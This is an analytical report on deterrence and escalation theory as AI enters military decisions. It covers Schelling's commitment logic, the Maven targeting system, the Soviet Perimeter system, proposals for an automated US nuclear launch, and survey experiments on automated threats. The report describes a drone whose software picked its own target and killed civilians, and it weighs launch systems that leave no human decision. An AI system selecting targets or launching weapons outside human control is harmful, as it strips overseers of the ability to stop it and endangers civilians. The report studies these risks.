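# Deterrence and Escalation Theory When AI Systems Shape Military Decisions

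## What deterrence theory says and where AI enters military decisions

Deterrence theory, a part of strategic studies, explains how states use threats to keep other states from acting against them. American economists and strategists developed most of it in the 1950s and 1960s, when neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could use its nuclear weapons on the other without risking its own destruction. Escalation theory explains how disputes grow from protests into wars, and how small wars grow into large ones. Both theories describe people who make threats, wait, interpret each other's moves and decide what to do. Armed forces now use software for part of this work. It finds targets and recommends attacks, and in some weapons it makes the final choice of what to hit.

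Scholars disagree about how much of deterrence theory still applies when AI shapes military decisions. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, an article on nuclear strategy, argues that existing theories do not apply once intelligent machines enter the nuclear enterprise. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, expects the effects to vary, because "military AI" covers tools as different as an intelligence database and an armed drone.

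The Cuban missile crisis illustrates the disagreement. In October 1962 President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade of Cuba to stop more Soviet missiles from arriving. As Soviet ships approached the line, American leaders could let one vessel through, put off boarding another and wait for word from Moscow. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, has imagined the same blockade with American ships carrying autonomous weapons that would fire at any Soviet ship that broke it. If Moscow believed the weapons would fire, the last decision about war would fall to the Soviet side, and that might deter better than any promise from Kennedy. But the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, which retells the scenario, points out that Soviet leaders could have thought the Americans were bluffing. A technical fault could also have made the weapons fire.

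In a milder version, the software only recommends, and an admiral with two minutes to answer approves what the screen shows. A person has made the decision, but the Soviet side cannot tell how much of it came from the admiral's judgement and how much from the program.

### The parts of a threat

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act. Compellence, a word that the economist Thomas Schelling coined, means using a threat to make an adversary do something or stop doing it. Kennedy's blockade did both, deterring new shipments and pressing Moscow to remove the missiles already in Cuba. Compellence is usually harder because the state has to start something and keep it up until the other side visibly gives way, whereas to deter, it can announce its threat and wait. Lonergan also distinguishes the two by the use of force, since deterrence has failed once the shooting starts but compellence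 can include limited violence. That distinction partly reflects Western thinking. Lonergan cites Dima Adamsky's finding that Russian strategists treat deterrence as a continuum running through peace and war.

A state can deter by punishment, which means threatening to inflict harm, or by denial, which means making success unlikely. A threat to bomb an invader's capital is punishment, and mines that would sink the invasion fleet are denial. Both work only if the target believes the threat. A threat's credibility is how strongly the target believes it would be carried out. This depends heavily on the target's estimate of the other side's resolve, which is how much loss or risk that side will accept to get its way on the issue.

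Suppose a challenger would gain G by acting unopposed, would lose C if the defender carried out its threat, and believes the defender would do so with probability p. The expected value of acting is then (1 − p)G − pC. If doing nothing is worth zero, deterrence holds when p is at least G/(G + C). If G is 10 and C is 90, the threshold is 10 per cent, which is why a nuclear threat can work even on an adversary who thinks it is probably a bluff. In these terms, punishment raises C, denial reduces the gain the challenger can expect, and credibility is p.

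Schelling also insisted that a threat must come with an assurance that compliance will bring safety, because a state that expects to suffer either way has little reason to hold back. If q is the probability of suffering C despite complying, the condition for deterrence becomes (p − q)C ≥ (1 − p)G. With the same prize and punishment and a p of 20 per cent, deterrence fails once q rises above about 11 per cent. Horowitz's ships would raise p towards 100 per cent if Moscow believed in them, but unreliable software would also raise q.

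### Bargaining and the ladder

Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) treated conflict as a form of bargaining. Two states in a dispute want different settlements, but both want to avoid the worst outcome, so each can gain from the other's restraint. Baliga and Sjöström's *Causes of War* (2024), which surveys the formal models that grew out of this idea, stresses that a tough move is a gamble. It wins a larger share if the opponent backs down and risks war if the opponent does not. Schelling illustrated the danger with a buyer and a seller who know each other's limits. Whoever first makes a firm offer wins, since the other can only take it or leave it. But if they bargain by post, each may sign a binding offer before the other's letter arrives, and the sale then fails even though both wanted it.

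*Arms and Influence* (1966) applied the argument to military force. A strong enough army can seize a province whatever its owner wants. But to make the owner cede the province or call off a war, the army has to influence the owner's decision, which depends mainly on the damage still to come. Schelling called the capacity to inflict such damage the power to hurt. On this view, military power serves bargaining as well as victory, and a bombing campaign can destroy its targets without changing anyone's mind.

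Herman Kahn, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, gave the best-known account of how such contests grow. *On Escalation* (1965) describes a ladder of forty-four rungs, from a mostly verbal crisis to a "spasm" war in which each side fires everything it has. In this account, states can escalate in steps. One side climbs a rung to show resolve, then pauses so that the other can answer, and either may climb down. Between some rungs, Kahn marked firebreaks, which are widely recognised limits such as the one between conventional and nuclear weapons. Firebreaks help because both sides can see them without any agreement.

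That mutual recognition matters more than the number of rungs on Kahn's ladder. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* defines escalation as an increase in intensity or scope that crosses a threshold which at least one side considers significant, so a state can escalate without knowing it. The article distinguishes deliberate escalation from inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts on purpose but fails to see how the other side will take it, and from accidental escalation, which follows from a malfunction, a mistake or an unauthorised act. These kinds can overlap in practice, as when a leader believes an accidental false alarm and deliberately launches. Kahn's ladder describes deliberate escalation best, but much of the worry about military AI concerns the other two kinds.

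### What the theory takes for granted

Deterrence theorists acknowledge that their models simplify. Baliga and Sjöström, for example, list the assumptions of their survey, among them two unitary actors, no misperception and no limits on anyone's reasoning, and note that other scholars have relaxed each one. Five assumptions about the people in a crisis matter most for this report.

- Choices belong to an identifiable decision-maker. A threat aimed at a government assumes that the government controls its forces. This already failed in the 1750s, when France and Britain both sent expeditions into the Ohio River Valley to stake claims there, local commanders clashed, and the two governments slid into a war that neither had intended. When software takes part, the choice is spread over the people who trained it, the officer who switched it on and the leader who approved its use.

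- The decision-maker dislikes disaster. Threats of ruin bite because leaders expect to lose their cities, their power or their lives. A program has no such stake unless its training has produced something that works like one, and Kenneth Payne of King's College London argued in 2026, from simulated nuclear crises, that language models bring preferences which the theory does not model.

- There is time to react. Kennedy and Khrushchev had thirteen days, in which both could have second thoughts.

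- The other side can read the decision-maker. Troop movements, speeches and past conduct all give evidence of intentions. The rules inside a weapon's software give almost none until the weapon acts.

- Preferences are fairly stable. A warning given on Monday should still describe the actor who has to honour it on Friday. Software can change faster than that: the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed American jet, has switched between two companies' autonomy programs in the middle of a flight, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

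Human leaders do not fit these assumptions well either. Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders bend new evidence to fit their existing beliefs and tend to see an opponent's conduct as more coordinated than it is. In *Between Peace and War* (1981), Richard Ned Lebow examined past crises and found leaders who challenged clear commitments because they were in political trouble at home, then persuaded themselves that the other side would yield. Lonergan places such criticism in a third wave of deterrence research in the 1970s, when scholars began to test the theory against cases. Because people already break these assumptions, an AI system that breaks one of the five is a new problem only if it does so more often than people do, or in a way that opponents have not learned to expect.

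### Three roles for software

The phrase "AI in military decisions" hides a difference in when a person decides.

A decision-support system gives commanders assessments, targets or options, and a person makes the final decision to accept or reject them. The danger is that acceptance becomes a formality. People tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias, and short deadlines leave less time to check. This is a problem for deterrence because a government may truthfully say that people made every choice even though a program set the pace and the options.

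An autonomous weapon moves the human decision earlier, because once activated it selects and attacks targets without further human action. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. The weapon may work as its makers intended and still hit something that its government would have spared for political reasons. For example, a naval patrol might ignore a provocation that would trigger an autonomous weapon to attack.

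An automated launch system moves the decision even earlier, possibly by years. Its owners set it in advance to fire when stated conditions are met, and no one makes a further decision. In Lonergan's view, this kind of autonomy can make a threat more credible if the adversary learns of it, but it can also destroy any assurance, because an adversary who complies late or only partly may find that nobody can call off the response. Horowitz's blockade ships fit two of these roles. Their guns would be autonomous weapons, and their standing order to fire when a line is crossed would make them a small-scale automated launch system.

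### What armed forces use in late 2026

Some militaries already use decision-support systems in war, though *What is Human in Judgment?* (Lauren Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes most such systems as still in research and development. Ukraine runs several that combine battlefield sensor data and recommend actions. Israel used two, Gospel and Lavender, to help generate targets in Gaza, though the Israeli military describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. The most widely used is the American Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds. All US combatant commands work with it, Defense One reported in September in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). NATO's own version became fully operational on 22 June, according to *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026).

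Maven puts the steps of an attack on one screen. Image-recognition models scan drone and satellite pictures and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst checks the label. The user can then compare the aircraft or other weapons within reach by time, distance and fuel, see them ranked, order a strike and watch the result. Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, answer questions in plain English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and help develop courses of action. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that in army exercises about twenty people using Maven matched the output of a targeting cell that relied on more than two thousand people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

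The war against Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, was Maven's largest test. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first twenty-four hours and more than 13,000 within thirty-eight days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. The first-day rate averages about one target every minute and a half, though staffs can prepare an opening list long beforehand. A spokesman for US Central Command, which ran the campaign, told Manson (2026), in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, that the tools assist human experts in a rigorous process. The amount of checking that process allowed is disputed. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that media reports attributed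 the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI; by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

The campaign also illustrates Schelling's distinction between destroying things and changing minds. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that it had met its military objectives in under forty days. Nearly nine months after the first strikes, O'Connor found Iran still attacking American forces in the region and few tankers willing to sail through the Strait of Hormuz. Both accounts can be true, because Maven made it faster to find and hit targets, but Iran's leaders decide whether to give way. The United States had the same difficulty in earlier wars, which it fought without such software, so the case is poor evidence that AI weakens coercion. It is still evidence against the hope that finding targets faster will make coercion succeed.

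Autonomous weapons are also in service, but people use the term for several kinds of weapon. Israel has long used the Harpy, a drone that loiters over an area and attacks on its own, and has sold it abroad. The drones routinely used in Ukraine are less autonomous. An operator picks a target and software steers the drone through the last seconds, so jamming the radio link no longer saves the target. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon by the definition above, because a person chose what to hit. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, and that people still decide whether to use it.

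Russia has gone further at least once. On 6 July 2026 a small drone with no radio link flew into the city of Zaporizhzhia after its operators had sent it towards a petrol station without designating a target. Its software picked one, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise, but the drone missed and exploded against an apartment building, killing three people. An analyst cited by Hindustan Times called this the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Investigators knew what the drone had done only because its computer, a consumer model that sells from $249, was not encrypted. From outside, a drone that picks its own target can look identical to one aimed by a person. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives will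 eliminate human targeting.

Larger autonomous systems are mostly still being tested. The US Air Force ordered two types of uncrewed jet into production in June, with a goal of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, and received the first two for experiments in September. In January Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling a swarm of more than 200 drones. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects in development, and congressional auditors who looked at ten found uneven preparation. Officials on six projects had identified risks in operational use, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

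Other plans have not yet been carried out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* makes clear that the command is still a concept, with a target date of October 2027, although The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* described it as already created. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April, anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it, and says that future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* cites a Pentagon official as saying that the department's AI does not currently select or strike targets by itself.

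Rules on autonomous weapons have not kept up with the weapons themselves. The 2023 US directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that leaves the level open. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reported that President Trump ordered an update to the directive in June. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the states party to the UN convention on inhumane weapons agreed on 21 November to take two years to draft an international instrument, but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty.

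There is less public evidence for automated launch than for any other role. No government has publicly acknowledged having a nuclear force that AI could fire without a human order. The closest known nuclear example is Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s that left the last step to human officers. Several nuclear powers have since pledged to keep people in control of any nuclear launch.

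## Threats that a machine is set to carry out

Suppose a state has threatened nuclear retaliation for any attack, and another state attacks anyway. The threat has failed to deter, and firing back will not rebuild the destroyed cities. If the attacker has held missiles in reserve, firing back will probably lead it to destroy the defender's remaining cities too. A leader who weighs only the consequences from that point on therefore has reason not to fire, and an attacker who foresees this has reason to doubt the threat from the start.

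A nuclear threat is harder to believe when less than national survival is at stake. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reviews work by the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found little evidence that nuclear weapons help states do more than defend themselves. Few targets believe that a government would start a nuclear war to win a piece of territory. If the target has a second-strike capability, meaning it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, carrying out the threat would be close to suicide.

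A threat is hard to believe when the leader making it would rather not carry it out. Schelling's answer was commitment, which means that a state removes its own option to back down later or attaches a penalty to it. The threat becomes believable if the leader no longer has a choice.

### Chicken and the steering wheel

The standard illustration is the game of chicken. Two drivers race towards each other, and whoever swerves first loses. If neither swerves, both die. In the version below, two states, A and B, want the same stake, worth 10 to whichever gets it, and a war would cost each of them 1,000. If both give way, they split the stake. The numbers are illustrative, and A's result comes first in each cell.

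| | B gives way | B holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives way** | 5, 5 | 0, 10 |
| **A holds firm** | 10, 0 | −1,000, −1,000 |

A's best move depends on what B will do. If B will hold firm, A should give way and get 0 instead of losing 1,000. If B will give way, A should hold firm and get 10 instead of 5. B is in the same position, so the game has two stable outcomes, one in which A wins and one in which B wins. The payoffs alone do not determine which one occurs.

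Now suppose A's driver pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window. A can no longer give way, so the top row of the table disappears, and B has to choose between 0 and −1,000. B does better by giving way, so A gets the whole stake.

This works only if B sees the wheel go while there is still time to turn. Schelling insisted on this condition, and Stanley Kubrick based the plot of *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) on a failure to meet it. In the film, the Soviet Union has a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks, but has not yet announced it. The wheel must also really be gone. A driver with a spare under the seat can still turn, and B may guess this.

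Most commitments that governments can make leave them a way to back out. A leader can vow in public to fight, put missiles on hair-trigger alert or give officers in the field the authority to launch, but Schwartz and Horowitz point out that in each case a person still has to decide to fire. An automated launch system is the extreme case because nobody makes that last decision. The political scientist Dan Reiter, whom they quote, reasons that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal". Schwartz and Horowitz add that this holds only if nobody has programmed the computer to take such costs into account. People also have to design the system and switch it on, and they may keep a way to switch it off. If they do, the opponent can gamble that they will use it.

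### The price of certainty

The same numbers help to assess whether such a machine is worth having. Suppose B holds the stake, and A threatens war unless B hands it over. If B complies, A gains 10. If B refuses and nothing happens, B keeps its 10 and A gains nothing. If B refuses and the machine launches the missiles, each side loses 1,000. By the formula for deterrence given earlier, B should give way if it thinks the chance of launch is above 10/1,010, or about 1 per cent.

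A machine that is certain to launch easily exceeds that threshold. But A must also account for the probability d that B refuses anyway, perhaps because it misreads the warning or thinks the machine is a bluff. A's expected payoff is then 10(1 − d) − 1,000d, which is positive only if d is below about 1 per cent, and few governments can be that sure an opponent will give in.

If the machine launches only 3 per cent of the time when B refuses, A's average loss from a refusal is 30 instead of 1,000. A now gains on average from making the threat as long as 10(1 − d) is greater than 30d, which means that d, the chance of refusal, must be below 25 per cent. A well-informed B should still give way, because 3 per cent is above its limit of 1 per cent. So against an opponent who believes the machine will do what it is set to do, making the launch certain puts A in much more danger without adding any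 leverage that A needs.

Making the machine certain to fire helps against an opponent who doubts that it exists. If B sees one chance in twenty that A has switched on a machine that always fires, B faces a 5 per cent risk of war by refusing and should yield. If the machine fired only 3 per cent of the time, the risk would be 0.15 per cent, which B could ignore. But an opponent who doubts that the machine exists is also the most likely to refuse, and if the machine is on, refusal starts a war. Schelling's solution was to threaten a shared risk of war instead of certain war, which is the idea behind brinkmanship.

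### What the Soviet Union built

Former officials and scholars disagree about how close the Soviet system Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, came to being a machine set to carry out a threat.

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes the Soviet launch procedure that included Perimeter. In peacetime the command network was physically unable to carry out a launch order. If sensors reported an attack, the leaders would confer by secure line and could send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order but did not itself launch anything. The General Staff would then wait for proof, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and the leaders would decide whether to respond.

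Perimeter was designed for the possibility that Soviet leaders would be dead before they could order a launch. The preliminary command also authorised a reserve command post to issue the launch order if it had confirmed nuclear explosions and lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. Rockets carrying radio transmitters could send the order straight to the missile silos, bypassing every level of command in between.

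The dispute is about whether anyone at the reserve post had to make a decision. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and concluded that almost nobody did. A small team would carry out mechanical steps, and the apparatus would do the rest. Blair's main evidence was a test on 13 November 1984. A mock war room in Leningrad activated a radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order from space to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

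Podvig (2006), in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*, objects that Blair conflated launch without local crews, which the Soviet system allowed, with launch ordered by a machine. The 1984 test fits this reading, since it demonstrated automation only after the order.

The men who worked on the system gave conflicting accounts. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, said in an interview for Hines, Mishulovich and Shull's *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (1995) that he and his subordinates had designed an automatic trigger with seismic, light and radiation sensors. By his account, two superiors approved it, but Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on another general's advice, and it was never built. General Danilevich recalled that the Soviets had explored such systems and stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable. But according to Burr and Savranskaya's *Previously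 Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009), several others interviewed for the same study said that the trigger was deployed, to be turned on only in a crisis.

A document from the time is better evidence than these memories. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party's department for military industry, complained that nobody had paid adequate attention to a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system, to be activated in a crisis "with a notification to the adversary". He would have had little reason to lobby for a machine that the armed forces had tested the previous November. Podvig concludes from such documents that the idea lacked support among the leaders and that the command system never operated in this mode. How much freedom the officers at the reserve post had is still unknown. David Hoffman, who wrote a history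 of the Cold War arms race, called them a "human firewall" in ABC News's *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. Some of the people Hoffman cites expected the officers to follow their criteria mechanically, and others thought they would hesitate.

Perimeter was kept secret, which would have been a blunder if it was meant as a commitment in Schelling's sense, but it seems to have had another purpose. The journalist Nicholas Thompson, quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), found that the Soviets built it partly "to deter themselves". A leader who knows that retaliation will follow in any case does not have to fire on an unconfirmed warning. Hoffman likewise told ABC News that the aim was to take pressure off ageing leaders and give them time. On this account, Perimeter let the leadership put off an irrevocable choice, which is the opposite of throwing away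 the steering wheel. Belyakov's version, which included notifying the adversary, would have met Schelling's condition, but the leaders did not adopt it.

The United States relied on people to guard against the same danger. Blair reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

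Perimeter may still be in service. Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, has said that it works and has been improved, but the blog Russian Defense Policy, discussing his remarks, notes that some experts doubt the system ever included the sensors. Analysts at RAND list a false indication of attack from the automatic version as one of three paths to an unintended nuclear war.

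### A dead hand for the United States

Lowther and McGiffin, two American specialists on nuclear policy, argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) that the United States might also need such a system because the time for a decision was shrinking. Soviet bombers needed hours to reach the United States, land-based missiles need about thirty minutes, and submarine-launched missiles about fifteen. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might leave six minutes. In that time officials would have to detect the attack, reach the president, agree on a response and send the order.

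Lowther and McGiffin considered four options. The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, such as missiles on trucks and trains. It could strike first when intelligence showed an attack coming. It could place its own fast missiles near its rivals and hope that shared fear led to arms control. Or it could build an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved in advance, and direct the forces. They stressed that this system would go further than Perimeter because it would choose the response based on its own assessment of the incoming strike.

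Their later article, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024), is more specific. After an election, the new president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would only remind the president of the earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would match the incoming strike to the nearest scenario and authorise the response. Several algorithms of different design would interpret the sensor data, and a person would step in if their results differed. In a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary so. This is much like Belyakov's idea, and it meets Schelling's condition.

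The weak point in Lowther and McGiffin's argument is the claim that speed requires automation. A fast decision matters only if waiting would destroy the ability to retaliate, and their own first option, forces that can survive a first strike, would remove that problem without a machine. They object that the country might have to absorb the first blow, lose many people and perhaps its leaders, and rebuild much of its arsenal around mobile missiles. But an automatic system would not save those people either, because launching missiles in return does not stop the ones already in flight. It could preserve the assurance of retaliation, which might deter the attack in the first place. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, responded to the original proposal by urging that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". The former officials who discussed the question in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and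 AI* also saw no American need for an automated chain of command, although they thought Russia's position was different.

### The Estonia experiment

No state has openly tried to coerce another with an automated nuclear threat, so Schwartz and Horowitz ran survey experiments instead of studying historical cases. They expected an automated threat to be more credible than the same threat under human control, and therefore better at making the target back down. They also predicted drawbacks for the state making the threat, because the target's citizens would feel more threatened, want more military spending, be less willing to disarm and expect more nuclear accidents.

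The scenario is set in 2030. Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin announces that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version Putin keeps the final decision, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on.

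The first study, in September 2023, divided 800 British citizens between the versions. People who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use, if NATO crossed the line, 12.3 percentage points higher on average than those who read that Putin would decide. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9 per cent of the Putin group. Overall support for crossing it was still between 42 and 47 per cent. Most of the predicted drawbacks of automation did not appear, perhaps because any explicit nuclear threat had already made people almost as alarmed as they could be. The exception was that automation raised the perceived chance of Russia firing by mistake by a little over 13 points.

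The first study's wording may have contributed to its result, since the automated version stated outright that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The second study, with about 1,060 citizens in February 2024, omitted that statement. The automated threat was still more credible, but the difference in willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024 the researchers showed both versions, in random order, to 117 members of the British Parliament. The MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, a difference of ten or eleven people. But they did not find the automated threat more credible, putting the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions, and they did not expect significantly more accidents with it.

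Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent". In their theory, automation makes a threat more believable, which makes the target yield. Only the first study found both effects. In the second, automation made the threat more believable but did not clearly change policy. The MPs changed their policy even though they found the threat no more believable, so something other than the commitment mechanism moved the people closest to real decisions. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when they could not reason with the opponent, or that an unprecedented machine would offer them a better excuse to give voters for retreating. Both explanations are plausible, but a government could get either effect from a frightening new machine that did not commit it to carrying out the threat.

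Schelling argued that every threat needs an assurance that the target can avoid the harm by complying, and the accident result weakens that assurance too. In the first study, automation raised the perceived danger of defiance by about 12 points and the perceived danger of compliance by about 13, so the gap between them did not widen. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could itself push a target to back down. That would make sense if backing down ended the crisis and led Russia to switch the system off. If the system stayed on, Britain would still face the risk of an accident after giving up Estonia.

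In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026), the same two scholars described the changes in attitude as "meaningful but modest," which seems right for the effects they measured. A real government would probably find these effects harder to achieve, because respondents in the study learned from trusted intelligence agencies that the machine was on.

### Proof, overrides and mistakes

A government cannot easily prove that its software will carry out a threat, whereas a driver in a game of chicken can hold up the steering wheel before throwing it away. Schwartz and Horowitz note that a state is unlikely to show an adversary its launch software, since the adversary might find a weakness in it. Even a full inspection would prove little, because the state could install another version the next day. If automated threats bring an advantage, states also have a reason to claim they have such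 machines when they do not.

A state can partly make up for a lack of proof by staging a test, staking its leader's reputation on a public announcement, or letting the other side intercept messages that support the claim. Schwartz and Horowitz think the claim would be more believable from an autocrat who distrusts the army, or from a leader who is losing a war and has little left to protect. They also argue that the target only needs to be worried, not convinced. In the worked example above, a 1 per cent chance of launch was enough. But the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent without any automation, and some of them still favoured crossing the line. Either they valued defending an ally far more than the example allows, or they did not reason in this way. The small doubt raised by an unproven claim would probably not have swayed them much.

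Politicians who have spent their careers gaining control over decisions are unlikely to hand the largest one to a program, and opponents know this. The Soviet record supports their view. The Soviet Union feared a surprise attack on its leadership and had a design for an automatic trigger, but the better evidence suggests that it rejected the design. A leader who did switch on such a machine would also want a way to stop it if the opponent complied late. That override is sensible, but it weakens the threat because the leader could also use it to back down if the opponent did not comply.

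Both sides can also make such a commitment. If A and B each set a machine to hold firm before learning that the other has done so, the result is the bottom right cell of the table, and neither can back down. With the payoffs used there, committing first is better than giving way only if the chance that the other side has secretly committed is below about half a per cent. Secrecy, which tempts states because it protects the system from attack, makes that chance harder to judge.

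Finally, the machine may fire when nobody has crossed the line. Suppose B complies completely and A wins its 10. If the chance of a false launch during the crisis is above about 1 per cent, A would still have done better to make no threat. If the system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misfiring each month, the expected loss would equal A's gain after about ten months. A fully automatic launch would also leave no role for an officer like Stanislav Petrov, who judged a Soviet satellite alarm to be false in 1983.

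How often a system misfires depends a good deal on its trigger. Perimeter's reserve post had to confirm nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, a signal that few accidents could produce. The machine in the Estonia scenario would respond to early warning of missiles or strike aircraft, and the American proposal also relies on sensors that detect weapons in flight. These triggers are faster but easier to set off by mistake. But a coercing state needs them, because a machine that waits for nuclear explosions at home cannot protect a conquest abroad from a conventional counterattack.

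### Pledges of human control

According to the Ukrainian news site Babel, US State Department official Paul Dean said in May 2024 that the United States, Britain and France had made a clear commitment that only people would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. He invited China and Russia to make the same commitment.

China did so six months later, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary of the meeting made the same point about human control. In War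 on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, analysts who had called for such a step, describe the result as modest progress.

That leaves five of the nine nuclear-armed states. Schwartz and Horowitz write that Russia had made no such pledge as of January 2026, and they do not credit India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea with one. Russia's missing pledge matters most because Russia has both a history with Perimeter and a recent record of nuclear threats.

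The gap may have come up at the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, relaying the South China Morning Post, reported that the three countries were seeking an agreement on human control. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued on 19 November repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* calls the declaration's nuclear language modest and non-committal, and mentions no pledge on human control.

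Countries without nuclear weapons have pressed nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control of these weapons. A UN General Assembly resolution of December 2025 called for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems, but no nuclear-armed state supported it, Pravda.Ru reported. At a conference in early December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons urged the nuclear powers to ensure human control. All nine nuclear powers boycotted the conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

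The existing pledges are political statements, and outsiders can't verify them any better than they could verify the machine itself. Schwartz and Horowitz want more of the nuclear powers to join a binding agreement and write the rule into their domestic law, so that a government that broke it would at least face worse consequences. A pledge also makes bluffing harder, because a government that has promised human control would have to admit breaking its word before it could threaten anyone with a machine.

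The wording also leaves room for dispute. Lowther and McGiffin insist their system would not give AI the authority to decide, because the president would have chosen every response beforehand. On that reading, a state could set its missiles to launch automatically and still say a human had made the decision, perhaps years earlier and about an attack that only resembled the real one.

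## Threats that work by raising the risk of war

A government that would never choose nuclear war can still take steps that might lead to one. It can stop an opponent's ships, put bombers on alert or order its pilots to fly close to the other side's aircraft. Each step adds some chance of a collision or a misread order, which could start a war that neither government chose. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". Brinkmanship means making such threats deliberately. Both sides share the danger, and the side that can tolerate less of it gives way.

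Schelling pictured two climbers roped together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other off, because both would fall. But one can dance on the loose gravel near the edge, and the other may concede to make it stop.

Unlike a driver who throws away the steering wheel in a game of chicken, the dancing climber can still stop at any moment, but cannot control whether a foot slips before then. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, call brinkmanship "a deliberate and controlled loss of control". The state sets the odds of disaster and leaves the result to chance. In their account, this scales down a threat too large to make in full, much as the machine in the earlier example did by launching only 3 per cent of the time.

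### The greatest risk worth running

Let W be the value to a state of winning a dispute, S the value of submitting and D the value of disaster. Suppose the state knows that its opponent will give way if it stands firm through a total risk r of disaster. Standing firm is then worth (1 − r)W + rD on average, and submitting is worth S. Standing firm pays when

(1 − r)W + rD > S, which rearranges to r < (W − S)/(W − D).

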